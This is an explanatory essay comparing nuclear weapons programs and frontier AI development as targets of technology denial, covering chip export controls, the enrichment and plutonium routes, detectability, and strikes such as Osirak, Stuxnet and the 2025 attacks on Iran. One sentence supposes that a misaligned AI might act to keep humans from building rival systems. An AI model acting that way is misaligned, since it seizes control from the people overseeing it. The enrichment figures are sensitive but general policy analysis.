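# AI development and nuclear programs as targets of technology denial

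## What does it take to build a bomb or a frontier AI model, and what does denial try to stop?

Technology denial means using export controls, sabotage, seizure or attack to prevent or delay another party's acquisition of a technology. Nuclear weapons are the classic target. For about eighty years, governments have tried to keep the number of nuclear-armed states small by refusing to sell certain materials and machines, secretly damaging foreign facilities and occasionally bombing them. Artificial intelligence (AI) is a much newer target; the United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. Officials, researchers and company heads now routinely borrow nuclear ideas when they discuss how to hold AI back. Whether those ideas fit depends on what it takes to build each technology and what the denying party hopes to achieve.

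### Means, aims and actors

The most common way to deny a technology is to withhold its inputs. A supplier refuses to export something, or a customs service seizes it on the way. According to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), Article III of the Non-Proliferation Treaty allows exports of nuclear material and processing equipment only to states that comply with the safeguards of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the international nuclear inspectorate. Some exporting states also follow common rules through the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Goswami (2026), in *A Strategic Assessment of Technology Denial Regimes*, traces the group to India's 1974 nuclear test, which used plutonium from a Canadian research reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for peaceful purposes.

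The American chip controls follow the same logic. They cover the chips most relevant to AI and the equipment and software for making them, so that China can neither buy the chips nor easily learn to produce its own. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) quotes a description of the controls as "the beginnings of a de facto non-proliferation regime". It also points out that the controls by themselves provide no way to verify where a chip ends up after its sale, or to stop a barred buyer from renting equivalent computing power through a cloud service or pooling many weaker chips. Denial can also extend to ideas. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers securing AI algorithms and data, and finds a precedent in the "born secret" doctrine of the US Atomic Energy Act, which classifies nuclear weapon design information by default.

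Covert sabotage damages a program while hiding who did it, or even that it was deliberate, since a sabotaged machine can look badly engineered. Open attack uses acknowledged force to destroy facilities, as Israel and the United States did at Iran's Natanz and Fordow sites in 2025. Withholding can only block what the target does not yet have, so once export controls have failed, a government may turn to sabotage or attack to damage what the target has already acquired. The threat of attack can also deter a rival without being carried out. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks et al., 2025) proposes that rival powers deter each other from seizing AI dominance because each could disable the other's AI infrastructure.

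Goswami distinguishes outright long-term denial from short delays meant to bring a country to the bargaining table, and argues that a denial effort can be judged only against its aim. Controls that set a program back by three years failed if they were meant to stop it for good, but may have fully succeeded if they were meant to gain time for a negotiation. The US Congress's former technical advisory body, the Office of Technology Assessment, took a modest view of export controls in *Export Controls and Nonproliferation Policy* (1994). It held that they cannot completely block the spread of weapons of mass destruction, but make a program harder and more expensive, which gives other policies more time to work.

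Persuasion targets the owner's desire for the program rather than the ability to build it. A government that gives up its program in exchange for trade or security may keep every engineer it trained. The University of Maryland's CISSM (2023) similarly divides four past approaches to dangerous technologies into three that try to deny access and one cooperative strategy aimed at demand. In practice the aims overlap, since an owner who faces long delays and high costs has more reason to bargain.

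A single state can try to deny technology to others, but it seldom controls enough of the supply. The Office of Technology Assessment observed in 1994 that the United States was the sole producer of very few technologies useful to weapon programs. States therefore work through coalitions such as the Nuclear Suppliers Group and, before it, CoCom, through which Western states withheld technology from Communist ones during the Cold War. Chip controls likewise need the cooperation of Japan, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. But coalition members quarrel, and *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) recounts mistrust, jealousies and violations inside CoCom, even though conditions for cooperation were unusually good. A misaligned AI, meaning a system that pursues goals its developers did not intend, might also try to keep humans from building rivals to it. Nuclear programs offer no precedent for this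 kind of denial.

### From ore to bomb

A nuclear explosive needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium, and neither occurs naturally in usable form. Uranium is about 500 times as abundant as gold and roughly as common as tin, according to the IAEA's *Introduction to the Nuclear Fuel Cycle*. But only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope needed for a uranium bomb, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238 (DIIS, *What is the Nuclear Fuel Cycle?*).

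The chain starts with a mine and a mill, which turn ore into a concentrate called yellowcake. A conversion plant turns the yellowcake into uranium hexafluoride gas. Centrifuges then enrich the gas by raising its share of uranium-235. Slightly enriched uranium can fuel power reactors, but weapon material requires much more enrichment. Enrichment capacity therefore largely determines breakout time, the shortest time in which a state could produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one weapon.

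Plutonium is made in reactors. A fabrication plant makes uranium into fuel, and some of the uranium-238 in that fuel turns into plutonium while the reactor runs. The spent fuel goes into storage, and a reprocessing plant can then separate out the plutonium. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Nuclear Fuel Cycle* (2021) lists reprocessing as a stage of the civilian cycle, because some operators use it to recover energy that a normal reactor cycle leaves in the fuel. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) gives much the same list of stages for ordinary nuclear power. A state can therefore get most of the way to fissile material with facilities that have a legitimate purpose, and the denying party has to decide how far to let it get.

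The remaining steps are to design a weapon, make its parts and assemble them. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Technologies Underlying Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1993) counts trained personnel, design knowledge and equipment as hurdles alongside the nuclear material. But *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) cites historical research finding that access to design information is often not enough for a country to acquire the bomb. Enrichment and reprocessing, in the middle of the chain, are therefore the natural targets for denial.

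### From chip design to a running model

A frontier model is an AI model at or near the highest general capability reached so far. Building one requires compute, the capacity to carry out an enormous number of arithmetic operations. Compute comes from AI chips, which are specialized processors usually descended from the graphics processors used for video games.

The chain begins with chip design. The American company Nvidia held over 90 percent of the market for data-center graphics processors when Sastry and colleagues wrote. The next step is lithography, which uses light to print the circuit pattern onto a silicon wafer. The most advanced chips require extreme ultraviolet light, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. Those machines took decades and billions of dollars to develop. Fabrication plants then turn the patterned wafers into working chips. In 2020, Taiwan's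 TSMC had about 90 percent of the contract market for the finer generations of chips, and Samsung had the rest.

Next, a developer or, more often, a cloud company installs the chips in a data center. Advanced training takes tens of thousands of chips connected by fast networks, along with cooling and a lot of electricity. A large site can cover several football fields and cost billions of dollars, and its builder needs permits and a power allocation before any chips can run. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only about 140 data centers exceeded 100 megawatts in 2023.

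Besides hardware, the developer needs data for the model to learn from, algorithms that determine how it learns, and people who know how to combine them. During training, the chips process the data and adjust a very large set of numbers, the model weights, until the model performs well. Developers measure the size of a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP). A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, required developers to report runs above 10^26 operations. After the initial run, developers usually train the model further on narrower tasks or on human feedback.

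Training produces a file that must be loaded onto chips to run, and every answer the model gives uses more compute. Running the model once for one user takes little compute compared with training, but serving millions of users takes a lot. Sastry and colleagues judged in 2024 that most AI compute already went to running models.

In an appendix, Sastry and colleagues compare chips to uranium and training to enrichment, though they acknowledge in a footnote that the fit is inexact. Enrichment changes the uranium, whereas training processes data and leaves the chips unchanged. On this reading, a chip is more like a centrifuge, a data center is more like an enrichment plant, and the AI chain contains no physical material like uranium. A party that blocks chip sales is therefore blocking machinery, and a buyer who already has the chips can use them for one training run after another.

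The products differ even more. Anyone who obtains a model's weights can copy them at almost no cost and skip the training run that produced them, whereas a bomb cannot be copied. Sastry and colleagues see no obvious nuclear parallel to the release of model weights, and consider it a serious threat to any regime built on hardware. A finished bomb can be stored for years without its enrichment plant, but a model is useful only while its owner has the chips and power to run it. Denial could therefore still have an effect after the model exists, at least against an owner who wants to run it at scale.

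### Questions for the comparison

The chains for building a bomb and a frontier AI model are so different that we need more specific questions than whether AI is like nuclear weapons. The Office of Technology Assessment offered an early version of such questions in 1993, when it wrote that controlling weapons of mass destruction depends on how hard the weapons are to make and how easy the programs are to detect. Sastry and colleagues propose four properties that make compute a promising target for governance, and they rate the other ingredients of AI and the trained model on the same four.

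| Question (and their term) | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Can outsiders see it? (detectability) | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
| Can someone block access to it? (excludability) | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Can inspectors count it? (quantifiability) | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Do only a few parties produce it? (supply chain concentration) | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

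These ratings are judgments, not measurements, and the paper acknowledges that its focus on deep learning, which needs unusually large amounts of compute, makes compute more likely to appear important. Still, the ratings rest on concrete differences between chips and algorithms. While one user occupies a chip, another can't use it, and whoever holds the chip can cut others off. Neither is true of a published algorithm, which makes algorithms hard to restrict, as the US government's failed attempt to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s shows.

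AI hardware may even be easier to deny than nuclear technology in one respect, the small number of producers. Some steps in the chip supply chain have only one manufacturer, whereas each dual-use item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group controls has between 6 and 59. Concentration helps a denying party only if the few producers cooperate. Goswami classifies denial efforts by these two conditions, supply control and cooperation, and rates both as high for nuclear technology, both as low for the encryption restrictions of the 1990s, and control as high but cooperation as low for supercomputers.

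The four properties describe an input at one moment. Denial takes years, and it provokes a response, so three further questions belong beside them.

An AI developer has more substitutes for what it is denied than a bomb-maker does. A bomb-maker without enriched uranium can turn to plutonium but has almost no other practical choice. An AI developer without the best chips might use more of the second-best, rent chips abroad, or help to build a domestic industry, which gains customers because of the controls.

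Physics sets a rough minimum for the fissile material in a bomb. No comparable minimum is known for the compute needed to reach a given level of AI capability, and better algorithms keep lowering the requirement. Sastry and colleagues therefore suggest that controls on compute may determine when an actor obtains a capability, but not whether it eventually does.

Bombs can wreck a centrifuge hall or a data center, but engineers, designs and stored material may survive, as may copies of an AI model's weights. Rebuilding a damaged program, called reconstitution, starts from whatever is left.

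### Who draws the comparison

In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) calls the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons ubiquitous in government rhetoric, policy debate and the press, and cites a US congressional commission that recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for advanced AI in 2024. Others use the comparison to argue for restraining AI. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres proposed an AI equivalent of the IAEA, and that OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman suggested an equivalent of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

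Scholars use the nuclear analogy in more varied ways. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history, strategy or institutions for lessons about AI. She sorts them into four areas: the early years of a transformative technology, security strategy, international institutions and agreements, and domestic safety regulation. Much of this work, such as that on liability rules for reactor accidents, has little to do with denying technology to a rival. Some of it is relevant, however. In his study of the Manhattan Project, for example, Toby Ord concludes from the success of Soviet spying that key AI ideas would leak even under security as tight as that at Los Alamos.

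Hatz defends the comparison against the common complaint that the two technologies are too different. She argues that it supplies a vocabulary for strategy, warnings about what will not work, and precedents for radical proposals, none of which requires close similarity. That seems right, but her defense offers less support for copying a particular denial measure, because an export control works only if the controlled item is hard to get elsewhere.

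The literature divides into two broad camps on whether AI has a controllable input. One regards AI chips as such an input, much like uranium. *Superintelligence Strategy* compares compute to fissile material, on the grounds that the amount of compute largely determines what an AI system can do, and recommends export controls to match. Sastry and colleagues also belong to this camp, with more reservations. The other camp sees no such input. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, published by AI Frontiers, argues that the nuclear regime is essentially an export cartel, and that a cartel needs something outsiders cannot get without it. The article concludes that AI offers nothing of the kind, citing chip smuggling, likely Chinese catch-up and software that anyone can copy.

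The two sides agree more than this suggests. The critics accept that export controls give the controlling country some time before competitors catch up, and Sastry and colleagues expect progress in hardware and software to weaken the controls. Neither side claims that chip controls could keep AI from others permanently. They disagree about how long the controls can delay competitors, and about whether it is worth building nuclear-style institutions around an input that others may learn to replace.

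## Why can fissile material be controlled?

The case for treating AI chips like uranium assumes that governments can control uranium, and up to a point they can. Every known bomb design needs kilograms of fissile material, and there are only two practical ways to make it. But one of them can now be done so cheaply and on such a small scale that other governments may not notice it, and at least one prominent specialist thinks export controls can no longer stop it.

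### The physical minimum

In a nuclear explosion, neutrons split atoms, and each split atom releases more neutrons that can split others. The reaction sustains itself only if, on average, at least one neutron from each split atom goes on to split another. In a small lump of metal, too many neutrons escape through the surface before they can split an atom. A bigger lump has less surface relative to its volume, so it loses a smaller share of its neutrons. The critical mass is the smallest mass that can sustain the reaction.

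The critical mass for a bomb depends on the fissile material, its density and its surroundings. R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), gave figures in a 2025 lecture for uranium inside a shell that reflects neutrons back. At 20 percent uranium-235 the critical mass is about half a ton, and at around 90 percent it is roughly 24 kilograms. Below about 6 percent, no amount is enough for a bomb. Most power reactors use fuel enriched to less than 5 percent, so a state cannot make a bomb from any amount of that fuel without enriching it further.

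Good design reduces the amount of fissile material a bomb needs. Compressed metal, for instance, has a smaller critical mass because neutrons meet more atoms on their way out. But a designer who halves the amount still needs kilograms, and even a hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to set it off. A better enrichment method makes the material easier to produce but doesn't change how much a bomb needs.

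Inspectors use the "significant quantity," which the IAEA's 2022 safeguards glossary defines as the approximate amount of material for which the possibility of making a bomb cannot be ruled out. It is 8 kilograms for plutonium and 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium (uranium enriched to 20 percent or more). The figures allow for manufacturing losses, and the glossary distinguishes them from critical masses.

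*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) explains that a bomb can contain less material than the significant quantity, which people often mistake for the minimum. It notes that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kilograms for plutonium, half the IAEA's value. If the IAEA adopted that number, it would have to inspect about twice as often, which it can hardly afford, so any change becomes a political quarrel among its member states. Although the true minimum is somewhat lower than the official figures suggest, a bomb still requires kilograms of material, and the case for control depends on that.

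### The work of enriching uranium

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two: a product with more uranium-235 and a waste stream, the tails, with less. The separative work unit (SWU) measures the effort. Houston Wood, Alexander Glaser and Kemp give the formula in Physics Today (2008):

ΔU = P·V(x_P) + W·V(x_W) − F·V(x_F)

Here P, W and F are the masses of product, tails and feed, and x is the share of uranium-235 in each. V is a value function that the physicist Paul Dirac derived:

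V(x) = (2x − 1) ln[x / (1 − x)]

V is zero for an equal mixture of the two isotopes and rises as the mixture approaches either pure isotope, so it measures how far a batch is from evenly mixed. The result is in kilograms, but it measures effort, not a mass of material.

Suppose a state wants 27.8 kilograms of uranium enriched to 90 percent, which contains 25 kilograms of uranium-235. It starts from natural uranium and leaves 0.3 percent uranium-235 in the tails. The feed must contain as much total uranium and as much uranium-235 as the product and tails combined, and these two conditions determine the masses of feed and tails.

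| Stream | Mass (kg) | Share of uranium-235 | V | Mass × V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 27.8 | 90% | 1.758 | 49 |
| Tails | 6,035 | 0.3% | 5.771 | 34,828 |
| Feed | 6,062 | 0.711% | 4.869 | 29,517 |

Adding the first two entries in the last column and subtracting the third gives 5,360 SWU, from about six tonnes of natural uranium.

Most of this work comes early. By the time the uranium reaches 3.5 percent enrichment, a typical level for reactor fuel, the six tonnes have shrunk to under 800 kilograms, and the plant has done about 3,380 of the 5,360 SWU. A state with a stock of reactor-grade uranium therefore has less than half of the work left to do. Wood, Glaser and Kemp estimate that it could produce weapon material about three times faster than a state without such a stock.

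The number of centrifuges needed depends heavily on the model. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Tracking the technology*, the machines of Urenco, a British, Dutch and German consortium, improved from 1 SWU a year or less to nearly 100 by 2004. Doing 5,360 SWU in a year would take more than 5,000 of the early machines but only about 54 of the later ones. Iran's first machines at Natanz, based on an early Pakistani design, were near the low end. Wood, Glaser and Kemp calculated that a plant with 5,904 of them could make about 90 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium a year from natural uranium, once the operator had rearranged a third of them for the final stretch of enrichment. That is roughly 3 SWU a year per machine, so about 1,800 machines would yield one significant quantity a year.

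Electricity is an even smaller obstacle. At 100 kilowatt-hours per SWU, a round figure for centrifuges, the enrichment takes 536,000 kilowatt-hours, or an average of 61 kilowatts over a year. For a rough check, the *Physics Today* article gives about 160 watts per square meter for a typical centrifuge plant, and 500 square meters as enough floor for about 2,000 of the early machines. Such a hall would draw about 80 kilowatts, or about 120 kilowatt-hours per SWU, so the round figure is slightly low for old machines but roughly right. Either way, the plant needs less than a thousandth of the power of a 100-megawatt AI data center.

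Better enrichment methods may eventually replace centrifuges, but newer methods have so far been disappointing. Acton recounts in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* that the American enrichment company USEC gave up on the national laser program in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion.

### The plutonium route

A state needs a reactor to make plutonium. Splitting about one gram of uranium-235 releases one megawatt-day of heat, which is what a one-megawatt source produces in a day. In a reactor that runs on natural uranium, a little less than one atom of uranium-238 turns into plutonium for every atom that splits, so the usual rule of thumb is that such a reactor makes about one gram of plutonium per megawatt-day.

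Eight kilograms then takes 8,000 megawatt-days, which is 320 days at full power for a reactor that produces 25 megawatts of heat, or 400 days if it runs four days in five. While it runs, the operator has to remove 25 megawatts of heat, about 400 times the power that the centrifuge plant draws for a comparable result.

The plutonium then sits inside intensely radioactive spent fuel, and the state must build a reprocessing plant to extract it. Kemp estimates that a dedicated plutonium program takes 5 to 10 years to get running. A state that already has a power reactor can go faster, because any uranium-fueled reactor makes plutonium that would work in a weapon. He thinks such a state could improvise the extraction with about six months of planning and three weeks of work. That is far more pessimistic than the usual view of reprocessing as a major industrial undertaking, and he cites no state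 that has improvised extraction in this way.

### Traces and bookkeeping

Each route leaves different signatures. A reactor's heat goes into a river, the sea or the air, where infrared sensors can detect it. Reprocessing releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas that forms in the fuel and stays there until a plant cuts the fuel up and dissolves it. Krypton hardly reacts with anything, so it is difficult to trap. Monitors can detect it downwind, although commercial reprocessing has raised the background level, which makes a small or distant source harder to distinguish.

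Enrichment leaves particles of uranium on surfaces. Inspectors wipe equipment and walls with a cloth, and a laboratory measures the isotopes in individual particles. This is how the IAEA discovered traces of highly enriched uranium in Iran in 2003, which suggested that some of the equipment had come from abroad. The method is very sensitive, but inspectors need access to the right room to take samples.

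The remaining sign of a nuclear program is its purchases. According to the Acronym Institute, a group of supplier countries known as the Zangger Committee has applied export controls since 1974 to a "Trigger List" of nuclear materials, technology and equipment. A buyer who asks for several listed items attracts attention even if no supplier agrees to sell.

The IAEA relies on accountancy to track material that a state has declared, much like stocktaking in a warehouse. Inspectors take the opening stock, add what came in, subtract what went out and compare the result with what they measure at the end. They call the difference "material unaccounted for." The method works because, apart from slow decay and what a reactor consumes, every gram of uranium or plutonium that entered a plant is either still there or has left.

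The schedule of inspections depends on how quickly a state could turn stolen material into bomb parts. The glossary puts this time at 7 to 10 days for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that is already metal, 1 to 3 months for material still inside spent fuel and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. Inspectors look for both the abrupt removal of a significant quantity and gradual theft that adds up to one. Gradual theft is harder to catch, particularly in a big plant. If a reprocessing plant handles 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and its measurements are uncertain by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore supplement the bookkeeping with seals, cameras and checks on the plant's design.

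A second gap in accountancy, which matters more for secret programs, is that it covers only what a state has declared. The full procedures begin only when uranium is pure enough for fuel-making or enrichment, so they do not apply to mining and ore processing. After inspectors discovered undeclared activities in the early 1990s, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives it more information and wider access in states that accept it. Coverage also varies by country. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* notes that safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan apply only to particular items, while the five nuclear-weapon states that belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty accept them under voluntary agreements.

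### Are nuclear plants easy to see?

People often argue that nuclear technology can be controlled because nobody can hide a nuclear plant, and doubt for the same reason that similar controls would work for AI. This was true of the first plants. *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan, 2025) reproduces Kemp's description of the wartime gaseous-diffusion plant at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, which pushed uranium gas through porous barriers. The plant covered 44 acres under one roof, had about 12,000 workers at its peak and by 1945 used nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. Diffusion plants draw about 10,000 watts per square meter, so they glow in the infrared. Reactors are also hard to disguise because of their heat.

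A small centrifuge plant, by contrast, is hard to detect. Wood, Glaser and Kemp compare its 160 watts per square meter to that of an average food-service building and conclude that infrared imaging cannot detect it. The pipes mostly run below atmospheric pressure, so a leak lets air in and very little uranium out. The uranium that escapes is undetectable beyond a few kilometers. A government would therefore have to know the plant's location before it could confirm its purpose.

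Kemp slightly overstates the contrast between old and new enrichment plants in his lecture. He compares Oak Ridge, which could produce enough material for 20 bombs a year, with a hall of about 2,500 centrifuges with the same capacity. By the calculation above, each centrifuge would have to do more than 40 SWU a year, about 14 times as much as Iran's early ones. A country that builds simple centrifuges could not match Oak Ridge in a hall that size. But it could produce one bomb's worth of material a year in a 500-square-meter building, which would already worry a neighboring country.

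The intelligence record supports him on the main point. In his account, US analysts did not officially conclude that the Soviet Union had centrifuges until 34 years after its first plant, although they watched no country more closely. They missed China's program for about 21 years and Libya's for 16. North Korea started its program around 1984 and revealed it 26 years later. Iran's began in 1985, and US intelligence learned of it around 1991 because it was watching people who also worked with Pakistan. The public learned of it in August 2002, when an outside group exposed it.

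Some of these intervals overstate the danger, because a program can go unnoticed for many years by doing very little. Kemp himself attributes the long secrecy of Libya's program to the slow pace of work. Even so, nobody found any of these programs by spotting a centrifuge hall from above. Surveillance of people and suppliers did better, but a state that builds everything at home has fewer suppliers to watch.

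Declared centrifuge plants pose another problem because they can switch quickly to making weapon material. A centrifuge holds only a few grams of gas, which an operator can flush in less than an hour. Kemp estimates that a commercial plant could switch from reactor fuel to weapon material in about a day, whereas a diffusion plant would need about a year. A full-size plant such as those in the Netherlands could in principle make enough for 800 bombs a year, so the first bomb's worth might be ready half a day after the switch, which could be too soon for anyone to intervene even if inspectors saw it happen.

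Even a hidden enrichment plant needs a supply of uranium hexafluoride gas, containing about six tonnes of natural uranium for one significant quantity. Wood, Glaser and Kemp therefore recommend monitoring the gas from the point where it is made. A state with its own mine and a secret conversion plant could avoid this monitoring, but it would then have to hide the mine and the conversion plant as well as the enrichment plant.

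### Kemp's case against supply controls

If small centrifuge plants are hard to detect, control depends on keeping states from building centrifuges. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, argues that this no longer works. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and its requirements have not changed, while machine tools, materials and engineering education have improved almost everywhere. He concludes that nearly all states can now build one without foreign help or controlled imports. A plant using these centrifuges to enrich enough uranium for one bomb a year might have cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

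For evidence, he studied the history of 21 centrifuge programs and interviewed technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, as he told MIT News' *3 Questions*. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had succeeded with minimal technical and human resources. In his lecture, he says programs took about 24 months on average to go from nothing to a working technology, not including construction of a full plant. Australia was the slowest, at about six years. It never employed more than six people on the project, and none had worked in a relevant field before.

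Peter Jenkins, in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, praised the research but doubted that one article would settle a dispute that has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945. There are good reasons for that caution. Kemp's examples of independent success include Australia, Italy and Sweden, which had strong engineering traditions. Most of the more worrying programs had help. Pakistan used designs that the metallurgist Abdul Qadeer Khan took from Urenco. Iran and Libya bought parts and blueprints from Khan's network, and Iraq's program floundered until German engineers joined it. This does not prove that these states could not have managed alone, but they evidently preferred to get help.

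Iran's case fits poorly with the 24-month average. Iran received its first blueprints and components in 1987 and tested its first complete cascade, a connected group of 164 machines, in April 2006. Part of that delay was political, since Iran suspended enrichment for a time after 2003, and Kemp's average covers only the development of a working machine. But rivals fear a running plant, and two years looks much too short an estimate for reaching that stage.

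The gap may lie in tacit knowledge, the skill that people acquire by doing a thing and cannot fully write down. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* contrasts it with the explicit knowledge in blueprints, which spies can copy. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, asks how large a barrier it is, and lists institutions that can run a big construction project among the things a bomb program needs. Both works came before Kemp's article, so neither answers it directly. The best example for their side is in Kemp's own lecture. Japan, despite its industrial strength, built a large enrichment capacity and almost all of it broke, because its engineers had not learned how to make the machines last. Kemp can reply that a state that wants a few bombs doesn't need machines that last for decades, which seems fair for the first bomb but weaker for an arsenal.

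He also concedes that export controls still hold back high-performance centrifuges and routes to a bomb that do not use centrifuges. They can make things harder for a government that manages research badly, as he thinks they did in Libya and possibly in Iraq. So the controls work best against badly organized states, and they limit how fast and how far other states can go.

Kemp's history undermines a popular piece of evidence for supply controls, the small number of nuclear-armed states. Italy and Sweden developed centrifuges but never built a weapon. In the MIT News interview, Kemp attributes such restraint to economic and security ties with countries like the United States, and to the stigma of nuclear weapons. If he is right, many countries without a bomb could build one but do not want to, and export controls do not explain why they have none.

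## How well did nuclear denial work?

Only nine countries have nuclear weapons, but if Kemp is right, denial may deserve little of the credit. Export controls, sabotage and bombing can delay a nuclear program, make it more expensive, or change whether a government wants one. There is fairly good evidence that they have caused delays, usually of months or a few years. But at least one government seems to have wanted the bomb more after an attack.

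### When states attack, and what it gets them

Attacks on nuclear programs are rare. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* counts more than a dozen times since 1941 that a state targeted nuclear facilities or materials in a country without nuclear weapons. Because that is too few for most statistical purposes, Fuhrmann and Kreps's *Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010) also counts attacks that governments seriously considered. Its data set covers 1941 to 2000.

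"Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace" found that a state was more likely to attack another country's nuclear program, or seriously consider it, if the two had fought before, if the other country was highly autocratic, and if their foreign policy interests diverged. Possible military retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter attackers. One exception was in 1994, when the United States considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held off, partly because it feared a war on the Korean peninsula. The targets in the data had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the finding is weak evidence about attacks on a nuclear-armed rival.

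In *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (2012), Fuhrmann and Kreps also draw on their 2011 study of whether attacks on nuclear programs work, which covers 16 attacks between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime attacks delayed the target's program only modestly. Wartime attacks were less effective, because the operation often failed or the attacker did not know where the important sites were.

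Sixteen cases are too few for a precise estimate, and governments do not choose their targets at random. They attack programs that frighten them, whose owners may be unusually determined to rebuild, and this makes attacks look less effective than they would be against an average program. They also avoid targets they cannot reach, which makes attacks look more effective. The United States considered striking China's program in the early 1960s but did not, so China's 1964 bomb test does not count as a failed attack.

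The 2011 study also found that the attacks that gained time came well before the target was close to a bomb. But early attacks are the hardest to justify under international law, because the attacker cannot point to an imminent threat.

### Iraq after Osirak

The most famous attack is Israel's June 1981 bombing of Osirak, a research reactor that France had supplied to Iraq. Many American officials regarded it as a clear success. Dick Cheney, the US defense secretary during the 1991 Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots for making that war easier for the United States.

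The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer studied Iraqi sources and interviewed scientists from Iraq's nuclear program for a 2011 study of Israel's 1981 attack on the Osirak reactor. In her account, Iraq had been drifting toward a weapons option before the attack but had no organized weapons program. Afterward, Saddam Hussein's government started a covert one with more staff and money. Its scientists turned from reactors to uranium enrichment, which was a harder and slower route for them. They wasted much effort, but Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability by the time the Gulf War interrupted them.

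Israel's bombing of Osirak made the project harder but also made Iraq more determined to pursue it. Whether Israel gained time overall depends on what would have happened at the reactor otherwise. Specialists still disagree about whether Iraq could have secretly made enough plutonium for a bomb while French technicians worked there and the IAEA inspected it. If it could, the attack may have gained Israel most of a decade; if not, the attack helped create the program it was supposed to prevent. Braut-Hegghammer's evidence favors the second reading, although some of it comes from Iraqi scientists who had reasons to describe their early work as harmless.

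The Gulf War showed how badly an attacker can underestimate a hidden program. American planners had two nuclear sites on their target list when the war began, but UN inspectors later found more than twenty. The bombing did not eliminate Iraq's nuclear program, which the inspectors went on to dismantle.

### Did denial cause the delays?

Iraq's wasted effort was typical of later nuclear programs, according to a 2012 comparison by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. By his count, governments launched seven dedicated weapons programs before 1970, and all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten launched after 1970, only three had succeeded when he wrote, and those took about 17 years.

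Hymans attributes the change to management. Many of the later programs were run by rulers who governed through personal loyalty. These rulers interfered in technical decisions, set impossible deadlines and promoted the wrong people, and good scientists stopped doing good work. On this view, foreign governments often took credit for delays that the programs' own leaders had caused.

Suppliers began to tighten export controls in the 1970s, just when the programs Hymans studied slowed down, so the same figures would also fit an argument that the controls worked. But Libya's failure is hard to explain by a shortage of supplies. The country made little progress even with the Khan network's help, and gave up its program in 2003 under American and British pressure.

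Both explanations can be true. A missing part may delay a badly run program by years, while a well-run one can redesign the machine to work without it. Kemp makes a similar point when he says that export controls still hold back governments that manage research badly. Denial would then have caused some of the delays, but the same measures would delay a competent program much less.

### Iran: sabotage

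Iran's nuclear program has faced almost every form of denial, and inspectors measured much of the program until 2025. The best-known act of sabotage was Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010 that most analysts attribute to the United States and Israel. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings, so the machines appeared to be failing on their own.

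Outside analysts estimated the damage from the Stuxnet worm using inspectors' centrifuge counts. In late 2009 and early 2010, Iran removed and replaced about 1,000 of the nearly 9,000 centrifuges installed at Natanz. Some may have failed on their own, because the model was unreliable. Even if Stuxnet broke them all, Iran replaced them within months, and Natanz produced more enriched uranium in 2010 than in 2009. The sabotage may still have slowed Iran's expansion by using up spare centrifuges and engineers' time. But nobody knows how fast the plant would have grown without it, so estimates of the delay involve a lot of guesswork.

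Later sabotage seems to have made Iran more ambitious. An explosion damaged Natanz in April 2021, and within days Iran began enriching uranium to 60 percent for the first time, calling it a response to the attack. Diplomatic pressure had a similar result in November 2024, when Iran answered a critical IAEA resolution by announcing that it would quadruple its monthly production of 60 percent material, according to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?* Iran might have found another excuse for both steps, but the stockpile that now most worries other governments grew during a period of heavy pressure.

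### The strikes of June 2025

Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites from 13 to 24 June 2025, and the United States struck three of them on 22 June. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026) lists seven affected facilities that had held declared nuclear material. They include all three enrichment plants then known to be operating, two at Natanz and one at Fordow, and several plants at Isfahan that converted uranium or made fuel. The strikes also hit an unfinished heavy-water reactor at Khondab.

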